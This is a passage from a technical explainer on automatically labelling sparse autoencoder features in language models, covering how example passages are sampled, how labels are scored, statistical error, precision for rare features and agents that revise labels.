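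With 500 features and this much spread, the chance error in the difference between two medians is about 0.01. The 0.04 gap in fuzzing is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.02 gap in detection could be. Random and stratified samples score almost the same, as expected if the bands hold equal shares.

Labels written from the whole distribution have an advantage on this test, because its activating passages come from the whole distribution too. EleutherAI made this point in its 2024 post, where labels from the top examples also did worse. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from the strongest passages were better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the weaker activations, a disadvantage that a test using only strong activations would not have shown.

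The embedding score reverses the order, possibly because the strongest passages produce short labels about a clear topic, and similarity between vectors mostly reflects topic. This score also agreed less with human ratings of the labels (rank correlation 0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing), so it is weak evidence for top examples.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer labelling models.

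### The buffer and the leftovers

The differences are much larger for single features than in the medians, where gains on some features cancel losses on others. For each kind of sample, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that did better with it.

| Feature | Examples used to write the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest only | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Buffer | Random | 0.93 | 0.95 |
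| Leftover food | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Leftover food | Random | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The labelling model wrote a label about buffers (things that separate or protect other things) when given the first feature's strongest passages. Its label from random passages also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature may respond to any word that starts with "buff", a pattern that is not explicit in either label.

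A detection score of 0.74 on 200 passages means 148 correct answers. If the label led to no mistakes on the 100 non-activating passages, it identified only 48 of the 100 activating ones. The label fit the strongest passages but was too narrow for the rest.

The second feature's strongest passages led to a label about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. The random passages led to a label about tokens that appear near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This label describes almost any English sentence, and its detection score of 0.54 is barely better than guessing.

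The scores suggest that this feature is about food even when it is only weakly active. By the same arithmetic, a detection score of 0.89 means that the food label identified at least 78 of the 100 activating passages. Only ten of those came from the strongest tenth, so most of the weaker passages must have fitted the label too. The pattern was probably present in the random sample, but the labelling model didn't identify it until it was given the clearest cases.

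The two rules fail for different reasons. The strongest passages can leave out some of the text that the feature responds to, and no labelling model can describe text it hasn't seen. Random passages may include all of that text but be too untidy for the model to interpret, which a better labelling model might fix. Two features are too few to show how often either failure happens.

### How many examples the labelling model can use

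Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of passages they gave the labelling model.

| Passages shown | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) |
| 20 | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.66 (0.54–0.76) |
| 40 | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |
| 60 | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |

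Scores rise slightly up to 40 passages and then level off, and the drop at 60 is small enough to be chance. For this labelling model and these instructions, showing more than about 40 passages had no benefit. A different model's scores might level off earlier or later.

Despite the plateau, 40 passages may not cover everything a feature responds to. The model was instructed to keep its answer short and not to list possible interpretations, and it was allowed to ignore uninformative examples. If the extra passages had revealed a third or fourth meaning, a model following those instructions would probably have left it out.

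Such an omission would also barely lower the scores. Half of the test passages are activating, so a label that misses a kind of text making up 2% of activations loses at most 0.01, and one that misses 10% loses at most 0.05. Van der Ben and colleagues note that labels from more examples may score better because they are more general, so a higher score isn't always a sign of a more accurate label.

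With only ten examples, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Van der Ben and colleagues drew examples repeatedly, and on three of the four measures, including detection, the ten best-scoring features in one round overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random groups would. Some of that instability came from the small tests, as discussed earlier. A researcher who selects features by their label scores should still repeat the process with a second set of examples before relying on the selection.

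### The chance of missing a meaning

Suppose that a share q of a feature's activating passages have a minority meaning, such as the chess commentary in the earlier example. One random passage misses that meaning with probability 1 − q. If the passages come from different documents, so that one doesn't affect the next, the chance that k of them all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

Setting this to 0.05 gives about 3/q passages for a 95% chance of seeing the meaning at least once, by the same reasoning that gave 3/p tokens for a rare feature.

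| Share of activating passages | Missed with 10 examples | With 20 | With 40 | Examples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 149 |

Going from 20 passages to 40 raises the median detection score by only 0.02. The better reason to use 40 is that the chance of missing a meaning found in 10% of the feature's passages falls from 12% to 1.5%.

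Seeing a meaning once may not be enough, because a reader could dismiss one odd passage as noise. For a meaning that appears in 10% of passages, the chance of seeing it fewer than twice is 39% in a sample of 20 and 8% in a sample of 40.

Stratifying by equal shares is never more likely to miss a minority meaning than random sampling is, and it helps when that meaning occurs at particular strengths. If a 10% meaning occurs only in the two weakest tenths and makes up half of each, a sample with two passages from every tenth misses it only when all four passages from those two tenths have the other meaning. The chance of that is 0.5⁴, or 6%, compared with 12% for twenty random passages.

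Sampling from equally wide bands can miss a rare meaning much more often. Suppose a meaning accounts for 10% of activating examples and occurs only in the lowest band of the first table, where it makes up 17% of the examples. Two passages from that band will both miss it 69% of the time, and the other eighteen passages come from bands where it doesn't occur.

The formula doesn't apply to a list of the strongest passages, because those aren't drawn at random. Whether a meaning appears in the list depends on how strongly it activates the feature. In the chess example, weather reports make up 90% of activations, so by the formula, twenty passages would miss them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But in a search of 100 million tokens, the top twenty passages include no weather reports about 70% of the time.

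Showing more top examples doesn't help much. In the same search, chess commentary still makes up about 97% of the top 40 and 87% of the top 200. A random sample of 20 would usually show that weather reports are the main subject.

In its post, EleutherAI tried drawing passages at random from each feature's top 200, which cover a different share of activations for each feature. They cover all the activations of a feature that fires 200 times, but only the strongest 0.2% for one that fires 100,000 times. EleutherAI concluded that labels based on top-activating passages were narrow and that sampling evenly from all activating passages worked better.

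### Grouping similar passages

Finding a rare meaning by random sampling takes many passages, and most of them repeat what the reader already knows. Grouping similar passages before reading them makes a larger sample practical.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation. It then groups them into five clusters by content, and a language model labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. A meaning that accounts for 5% of the excerpts would contribute about 50, which is often enough to form its own cluster.

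Limiting the sample to the top 1% of excerpts excludes most activating excerpts for a neuron that is active everywhere, but none for a rare SAE feature. The excerpts are 512 tokens long, so a feature with a density of one in 100,000 fires in at most about 0.5% of them, all of which fall within the top 1%.

The method always produces five labels per feature. If a feature has only one meaning, several of its labels should be nearly the same, so the paper uses their similarity to measure how many meanings a feature has. The main drawback is speed. At nine minutes per feature on one graphics processor, labelling an SAE with 131,072 features would take more than two years, so the method suits a short list of important features.

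Variety may also matter more than the number of examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes new text to activate a chosen feature. On the paper's measure of variety, eight of its passages amounted to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for passages from a corpus search.

Labels from the generated passages fitted 38% of other activating passages, while labels from corpus passages fitted 71%. The paper attributes this difference to the lack of variety in the generated passages. Generated text may also differ from real text in other ways that affect the label.

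### How long each excerpt should be

Paulo and colleagues found that moderate changes to the length of their 32-token excerpts made no significant difference to the scores, so 32 tokens seem to be enough for most features.

That result doesn't cover features that depend on text further back. If such features are a small minority, labelling them badly would barely affect a median score. Short test excerpts would also hide the problem, because if they also leave out that earlier text, even a correct label may score poorly, and a longer excerpt at the labelling stage wouldn't raise the score.

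Forty excerpts of 32 tokens take up the same 1,280 tokens as ten excerpts of 128. If a meaning appears in 10% of a feature's examples, the chance of missing it is 1.5% with forty excerpts and 35% with ten. Short excerpts are therefore a sensible default unless a feature seems to need more context.

The position of the active token in the excerpt also matters. In Paulo and colleagues' excerpts, it could be anywhere. If all positions are equally likely, a quarter of the excerpts have fewer than eight tokens before it, so they may leave out whatever caused the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by showing the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. A dashboard for human readers could also show a few tokens after it.

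To find features that need longer excerpts, a researcher can cut an activating passage down to the 32 tokens ending with the active token and run the model on that shorter passage. If the feature no longer fires, it depends on earlier text. Checking three passages for each of 131,072 features means processing fewer than 13 million tokens, which takes about 35 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed before.

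Marking the active tokens also requires a threshold. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) marks only tokens above 10% of the feature's maximum. For the exponential feature in the first table, 59% of activations are below that level, so many of the weaker excerpts would have nothing marked. A threshold based on each excerpt's own maximum avoids this problem. Printing activation strengths beside the excerpts is optional for a labelling model, because it raised median scores by only about 0.01 in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

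### A mixed display

A dashboard that shows both strong and typical passages guards against the buffer error and the leftovers error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activations. The following version uses 40 passages, the number at which Paulo and colleagues' scores levelled off.

| List | Passages | Reason |
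|---|---|---|
| Strongest, one per document | 10 | Makes a pattern easier to see, as with the leftovers |
| Three from each tenth of the activations | 30 | Shows what the feature usually fires on, as with the buffer |

If a meaning appears in 10% of a feature's activating passages, the chance of missing it in a sample of thirty is 4% or less. For the strongest activations, ten passages are usually enough to recognise a pattern, and more would mostly repeat it.

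The two lists should stay separate, with the activation strength printed beside each passage. For the invented chess feature in a search of 100 million tokens, the first list would probably contain only chess commentary, and the second would contain about 27 weather reports and three passages on chess. A reader could see that the feature has two meanings and that chess is the rarer and stronger one. Combining the lists would make chess appear to account for a third of the activations, when its true share is a tenth.

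The earlier search saves enough text for this. It keeps 200 random passages for each feature. The program can remove any that are also among the ten strongest, sort the rest by strength and divide them into ten groups of about twenty. Three passages from each group go on the dashboard and another ten from each are set aside for testing the label, leaving about seventy spare. If a feature fires in fewer than 40 documents, the dashboard can show one passage from each document not needed for testing.

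There seems to be no published evidence that a mixture gives higher average scores than a random sample. Judging by Paulo and colleagues' figures, any improvement in the median would probably be small. A mixture helps with features like the two above, where relying on one kind of sample lowered the detection score by 0.19 or 0.35.

The labelling model could also write one label from each list, which takes two calls but no extra passages. If the labels match, the feature's meaning probably doesn't depend much on activation strength. If they differ, the test passages can help decide between them. For Paulo and colleagues' two features, the label from the random examples would have scored higher on detection for the buffer, and the label from the top examples would have scored higher for the leftovers. When both labels score badly, or each fits a different part of the activation range, the feature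 may need a two-part label.

Picking the higher of two scores makes the winner look better than it is. In an extreme case, the PRISM paper gave neurons in GPT-2 XL five labels each, all belonging to other neurons. The labels averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the best of each five averaged 0.65. The winning label's final score should therefore come from passages not used to choose it, such as the seventy spare ones.

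## Testing a label on text it was not written from

To test a label, a researcher gives the label and some text, but not the feature's real activations, to another language model, called the scorer. The researcher then measures how well the scorer predicts where the feature fires. A low score can come from a bad label or from a scorer that applies a good label badly. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores, so scores from different scorers aren't comparable.

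### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues devised the simulation method for neurons in 2023. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations at every token. The table shows an invented feature and two candidate labels.

| | We | crossed | the | old | bridge | at | dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted from "bridges" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
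| Predicted from "verbs of motion" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this sentence, "bridges" scores 0.96 and "verbs of motion" scores −0.21.

In detection, the scorer judges only whether a whole passage activates the feature, and the score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues show their scorer some sample questions about the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for a passage that mentions the tight end Rob Gronkowski, and no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* and one about a defensive end. A scorer using this label could easily get the defensive end passage wrong.

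In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. With the same football label, marks on "tight end" are correct, but marks on "about" and "men" are wrong, even in a sentence about football coaches.

Simulation uses the most input tokens because it requires a prediction for every token. For 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues estimate about 105,000 tokens for simulation, 20,000 for fuzzing and 17,000 for detection.

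The same label can get very different results on the three scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that often fires on the word "is", with a label about verbs that link a subject to more information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in most passages whether or not the feature fires. Another label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked web address from other marked text is easy, but simulation requires the scorer to work out which parts of the address activate the feature.

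Sometimes no description of the input would score well. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its label has a detection score of 0.6. For a feature like this, the promoted tokens on the dashboard may be a better guide.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A narrow label can score far too high when all the activating passages in a test are strong ones. Suppose a label fits 95% of the passages in the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and 45% of the rest, and the scorer correctly rejects every inactive passage. If half the test passages are inactive and the other half come from the strongest tenth, the label scores 97.5%. If the activating half comes from the whole range, the label fits only 50% of that half and scores 75%. The buffer label described earlier is a real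 example.

The opposite fault is a label that also fits text where the feature doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues cite a feature from Bills and colleagues that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high simulation score. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

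Random inactive passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose "stop" appears in 1% of passages, and the feature fires in a tenth of those. Then 0.9% of inactive passages contain the word, and a test with 50 random inactive passages has a 64% chance of including none that contain it. The label "stop" would then get a perfect score, even though the feature does not fire in nine out of ten passages that contain the word.

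### Choosing the test passages

The passages used to test a label should come from different documents than the passages used to write it. The "lentils" label from the earlier example would pass a test on other passages from the same soup recipe. The random sample in the search outline can contain several passages from one document, so the program should assign each document, together with any copies of it, to either labelling or testing.

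Activating passages should come from every band of activation strength, and it helps to report accuracy separately for each band, because an average can hide differences between them. Paulo and colleagues did this and found that accuracy fell towards the weaker bands for every kind of label, not only those written from the strongest examples.

The test also needs two kinds of passages where the feature is inactive. Random ones show how often the label wrongly fits ordinary text. Hard negatives, such as "the bus will stop here" for the "don't stop" feature, resemble the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because few of them contain the word.

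One way to find hard negatives is to search for the words on which the feature fires most often and keep the passages where it doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels were too vague to distinguish such features.

### A test with harder negatives

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test with all of these parts. The paper is mainly about a side effect of SAE training. In many models, a few extremely large values put most of the variation in activation vectors along a single direction, and an SAE may use dozens of features to reconstruct that direction. To test whether this makes features harder to interpret, the researchers labelled features from eight language models.

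| Step | Text | Passages for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | About 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles | Up to 10 of the strongest, plus 5 from each quarter of the activations |
| Testing the label | About 500,000 tokens of other Wikipedia articles | Up to 50 activating passages from across the four quarters, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones where a feature with a similar direction fires |

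A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion each wrote one-sentence labels and scored the other model's labels. For every passage, the researchers recorded how strongly the scorer favoured "yes" over "no". The score is the chance that this preference is stronger for a random activating passage than for a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5, as with detection, but the scales otherwise differ.

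The table gives average scores for 100 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE for each model.

| Model | Qwen's labels, random negatives | Qwen's labels, hard negatives | Mistral's labels, random negatives | Mistral's labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
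| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Scores fell for every model when the negatives were harder. The average over the eight models dropped from 0.79 to 0.68 for Qwen's labels and from 0.76 to 0.68 for Mistral's. A score of 0.68 means the scorer ranks an activating passage below a similar inactive one about a third of the time.

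Using hard negatives also removed most of the differences between models. With random negatives, Qwen's labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.08 higher than its labels for GPT-2, but with hard negatives both sets of labels scored the same. The larger model's features may be easier to place in the right general area without being easier to describe exactly.

Some of the drop may not be due to the labels. If two features respond to nearly the same text, one sentence may be too short to separate them. These SAEs also keep only the 64 strongest features at each token, so a feature can be inactive on text that fits its label because others were stronger. It is worth reading some of the failures before rewriting a label. Both labelling models are also far weaker than the best available in 2026, which might write more precise labels.

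Half a million tokens is a small sample for rare features. By the counting rule used earlier, a feature needs a density of about one in 8,000 to have a 95% chance of at least 50 active tokens, and clustering raises the required density. Because "up to" in the design sets only a maximum, the score of a rarer feature may depend on only a handful of activating passages.

### How far a score can move by chance

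If a label gets a share a of n independent passages right, the standard error of its score is

√( a(1 − a) / n ).

A label that scores 0.74 accuracy on 200 passages has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 0.03. Its accuracy on similar text is probably within two standard errors of that score, between about 0.68 and 0.80.

| Test passages | Standard error at an accuracy of 0.74 | Approximate 95% range |
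|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.51–0.97 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.65–0.83 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.68–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.71–0.77 |

The row for 14 passages matters because SAEBench, a public set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses that number. In one of its tests, a language model labels features and then predicts which passages activate them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 14 passages as two of the strongest, two drawn with a preference for stronger activations, and ten random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues, who say they follow SAEBench's defaults, also used 14 passages but list two of the strongest, ten drawn by strength, and two random ones.

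A rare feature is inactive in nearly all random passages, so under the split that Wang and colleagues describe, a scorer that always answers no gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. Under the other split, always answering yes gets 86%. A score of 0.75 would therefore be slightly better than a constant answer under the first split and worse under the second, so interpreting a SAEBench score requires knowing the settings of the run that produced it.

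Fourteen passages are too few to rank individual features by label accuracy. Suppose one label has a true accuracy of 0.84 and another 0.74. On 14 passages each, the worse label scores higher 19% of the time and the two tie 15% of the time. On 200 passages each, the better label ties or loses only about 1% of the time. A perfect score on 14 passages is also weak evidence, because a label with a true accuracy of 0.9 gets one 23% of the time.

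A researcher comparing two labels for the same feature should test both on the same passages. Passages where both labels are right or both are wrong then cancel out, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise than testing each label on different passages would.

Comparing whole SAEs is easier, because chance errors on single features partly cancel when averaged. The spread in Paulo and colleagues' detection scores suggests that true accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The table shows three ways of dividing 14,000 test passages, based on that figure.

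| Features scored | Passages for each | Standard error of the SAE's average |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 0.019 |
| 140 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.006 |

Scoring many features on a few passages each gives a better estimate of an average, although it also requires writing more labels. A small test can therefore suit SAEBench's purpose but be too small for deciding whether to trust one label. The number of features also matters. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 features per SAE but averaged only a random 100 of them, which by the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.02. A difference of 0.03 between two such SAEs could easily be chance.

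Averaging over many features doesn't remove errors that they all share. In the study of massive activations, the researchers also trained SAEs after removing the dominant direction, then compared the 100 features in each SAE that most affected the model's predictions. For GPT-2, the average score with random negatives rose by 0.26 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them. When they swapped roles, it rose by only 0.05, and with hard negatives it fell by 0.01. The apparent improvement depended heavily on which model wrote the labels and which passages were in the test, even though each average covered 100 features.

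A high average label score is also weak evidence that the features are useful for steering. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between label scores and success at steering a model's output. The SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

### False alarms when a feature is rare

Most tests contain about as many activating passages as inactive ones, but in ordinary text a feature is almost always inactive. Suppose a feature fires in 0.1% of passages, and its label fits 90% of those (its recall) and 1% of inactive passages (its false-positive rate). On a balanced test, the label's accuracy is (90% + 99%)/2, or 94.5%.

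In a million ordinary passages, the feature fires in 1,000, and the label fits 900 of them. But the label also fits 9,990 of the 999,000 inactive passages. Its precision is therefore

900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8%.

More than nine in ten passages that fit the label don't activate the feature. In the next table, recall stays at 90% and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Score on a balanced test | Precision in ordinary text |
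|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 94.5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 94.95% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 94.995% | 90% |

Across the last three rows, precision rises from 8% to 90% while the test score changes by half a percentage point. A test with 100 random negatives is too small to distinguish these rows reliably, because a label with a 1% false-positive rate has a 37% chance of producing no false positives.

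Low precision matters when someone uses a label to predict when a feature will fire. If the label is "requests for medical advice", a reader will expect the feature to fire on most such requests. If it fires on only 8% of them, a monitor built on the feature will miss the rest. Recall matters more to a reader who only wants to know what is in a passage where the feature has already fired.

For precision to be at least 50% in this example, the false-positive rate has to be below 0.09%. By the rule of three used for empty searches, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,300 random inactive passages with no false positives. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, this would cost about 20 cents per feature, which is cheap for a few important features but adds up to about $26,000 for a whole dashboard covering an SAE with 131,072 features.

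Testing a label on hard negatives reveals its mistakes with far fewer passages than testing it on random ones. But the error rate on hard negatives doesn't give the label's precision, because they are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. It is better to report three figures separately: the share of activating passages that the label fits, its error rate on random negatives, and its error rate on hard negatives.

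Researchers can also measure precision directly by collecting text that fits the label, running it through the model, and counting how often the feature fires. For a label such as "the word 'stop'", a simple text search can find examples. Gao and colleagues used a method that writes every label as a set of word patterns, some with gaps that any word can fill. The method trims an activating passage from the left to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then checks which of the remaining words can change. Matching these patterns against a corpus takes little compute, which makes precision easy to estimate, but word patterns can't express most of the ideas that an English label can. For labels about a topic or a tone, a language model can write the test text, as the next section describes.

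### The 2023 audit of neuron labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, directly measured the precision and recall of labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues had published these labels for about 300,000 neurons. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8, so they tested only labels that had done very well on the original test.

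To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous ones.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its label (precision), and 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. The labels had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels from randomly chosen neurons. The labels therefore contained real information but did not reliably describe when a neuron fires.

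Simulation scores could be high despite these errors because each came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is about 50%. If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of including it, so the label would almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, but the simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide much of any relationship.

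The audit counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues had claimed only that high-scoring labels explained most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the activations the labels missed may therefore be weak ones that they were never meant to cover.

These error rates apply to neurons, and SAE features are easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token. Their median detection score of about 0.74 isn't directly comparable with the audit's figures because it combines missed activations and false alarms into one number. Their test also used random negatives, which probably don't reveal the kind of false alarm the audit was designed to find.

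The type of SAE also affects these errors. Using word-pattern labels, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs that keep a fixed number of features at each token with the older kind that penalises total activation. The fixed-number SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of the older kind and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times as high). They took this as evidence that the fixed-number SAEs have fewer spurious activations. If so, the SAE causes some of the recall missing from a label's score.

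## Finding evidence the corpus does not contain

A larger search can only find text that is already in the corpus. To test a feature on other text, a researcher can write new sentences that fit its label, or place single tokens in a short template, and see whether the feature fires. The researcher can also force the feature to fire and see how the model's output changes.

### Writing text that should activate the feature

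A dashboard shows where a feature fires, but not where it might be expected to fire but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples. To estimate it, they searched 2 million tokens and took 15 passages for each feature: the ten with the strongest activations, and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They trimmed each passage to the active token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new passages similar to those fifteen. A feature that fires on seven of the ten has an estimated sensitivity of 0.7.

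The writing model received the passages but no label. When text written from a label fails to activate a feature, the cause could be either the label or the feature, and leaving out the label rules it out as the cause. In early trials, adding machine-written labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had at least 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of their trimmed excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87 across several SAEs of this size, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features. The larger SAEs may score lower because their features are more specialised. For example, a general mathematics feature may stop firing on algebra once the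 SAE has a separate algebra feature.

A good label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. The table covers the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test.

| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

A test on random passages where the feature is inactive rarely reveals low sensitivity or an overly broad label, because few of those passages mention the feature's subject.

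The eight zeros should be interpreted cautiously. For three of them, Tian and colleagues note that the new passages began with the text meant to activate the feature, which may be why it didn't fire. About 30% of all the new passages had five or fewer tokens before that text. Most of these still activated their features, but they failed more often than passages with longer openings. Ten failures out of ten also don't prove that a feature never fires on such text. Even if the passages were independent, the feature's true activation rate could be as high as 26%.

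Annotators compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples to check whether the writing model was at fault. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Poor writing therefore explains few of the failures, at least for features with high label scores, the only ones checked. But a feature may depend on something people don't notice, such as how a word divides into tokens.

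### Agents that revise their own labels

A researcher can revise a label that fails on new text and test it again. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated this process with GPT-5. Their system reads a feature's ten strongest passages from Neuronpedia and proposes four explanations. It writes text to test each one, measures the feature's activation on that text, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries different text. The final label combines the accepted explanations, so a feature with two meanings can have a two-part label.

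One feature of the model Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia label about negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature didn't fire when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the revised label covers only "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed at its baseline, so the new label explicitly excludes ordinary locks.

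Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with labels from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. They had a model write sentences from each label and counted how many pushed the feature above half its highest activation in the ten original passages. The share averaged 59% for SAGE and 30% for Neuronpedia's method across four layers in each of three models. On held-out examples, the average correlation between predicted and real activations rose only from 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.71 with SAGE.

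The larger gain came on the test most like SAGE's own procedure, since both use sentences written to activate the feature. The sample also had only ten features per layer, so one feature could move a layer's average by up to ten percentage points.

### Trying every token in a short template

SAGE still needs examples from a corpus to begin, but DAFI, an agent built by Liu and colleagues, can start without them. It puts each of Gemma 2 2B's 255,994 ordinary tokens after the beginning-of-sequence marker and records which ones activate the feature. If the results are unhelpful, the agent can put other words before the token and repeat the scan. It then writes a label and revises it for up to ten rounds.

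The researchers tested this on 100 Gemma Scope features, starting from either token probing or Neuronpedia's examples. A language model wrote prompts that should activate the feature according to the label, and prompts on closely related subjects that should not. Coverage is the share of the first group that activated the feature, and rejection is the share of the second group that didn't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two.

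| Starting evidence | Input score before revision | Input score after revision | Final coverage | Final rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia examples | 82.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Token probing | 72.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

Revision closed most of the gap, and the remaining gap was entirely in coverage. Labels based on probing excluded the wrong text at least as well, but more of the prompts that matched them failed to activate the feature. A label learned from isolated tokens may omit something that the surrounding text must contain for the feature to activate.

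The final scores probably overstate how well both methods perform, because the agent keeps the best version from several rounds and is allowed to rewrite the test prompts as a repair. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at either score alone.

### When a full corpus pass is cheaper

One scan of the vocabulary processes 511,988 token positions, because each prompt contains the marker and one candidate. Follow-up scans for the 100 features added 8,274,156 positions, an average of about 83,000 per feature. Interpreting one feature therefore takes about 0.59 million positions, compared with 4.72 million for the corpus pass behind Neuronpedia's dashboards.

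If these costs simply add up, the corpus pass becomes cheaper at eight features. But the first scan can record every feature's activations at once, so it only has to run once. The cost for n features is then about

511,988 + 82,742 × n

positions, which exceeds the cost of the corpus pass from 51 features upwards.

| Features | Separate first scans | One shared first scan | Corpus pass |
|---|---|---|---|
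| 1 | 0.59 million | 0.59 million | 4.72 million |
| 8 | 4.76 million | 1.17 million | 4.72 million |
| 51 | 30.3 million | 4.73 million | 4.72 million |
| 100 | 59.5 million | 8.79 million | 4.72 million |

The last row matches Liu and colleagues' total for the 100 features, which is 86.2% more than the corpus pass. They suggest that sharing the follow-up scans between features would reduce this total.

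The average of 83,000 positions per feature comes entirely from five of the 100 features, which averaged about 1.65 million positions each in follow-up scans. The other 95 led to no follow-up scans. If a set of features included three like these five, its follow-up scans would typically cover more positions than the corpus pass, however many features the set contained.

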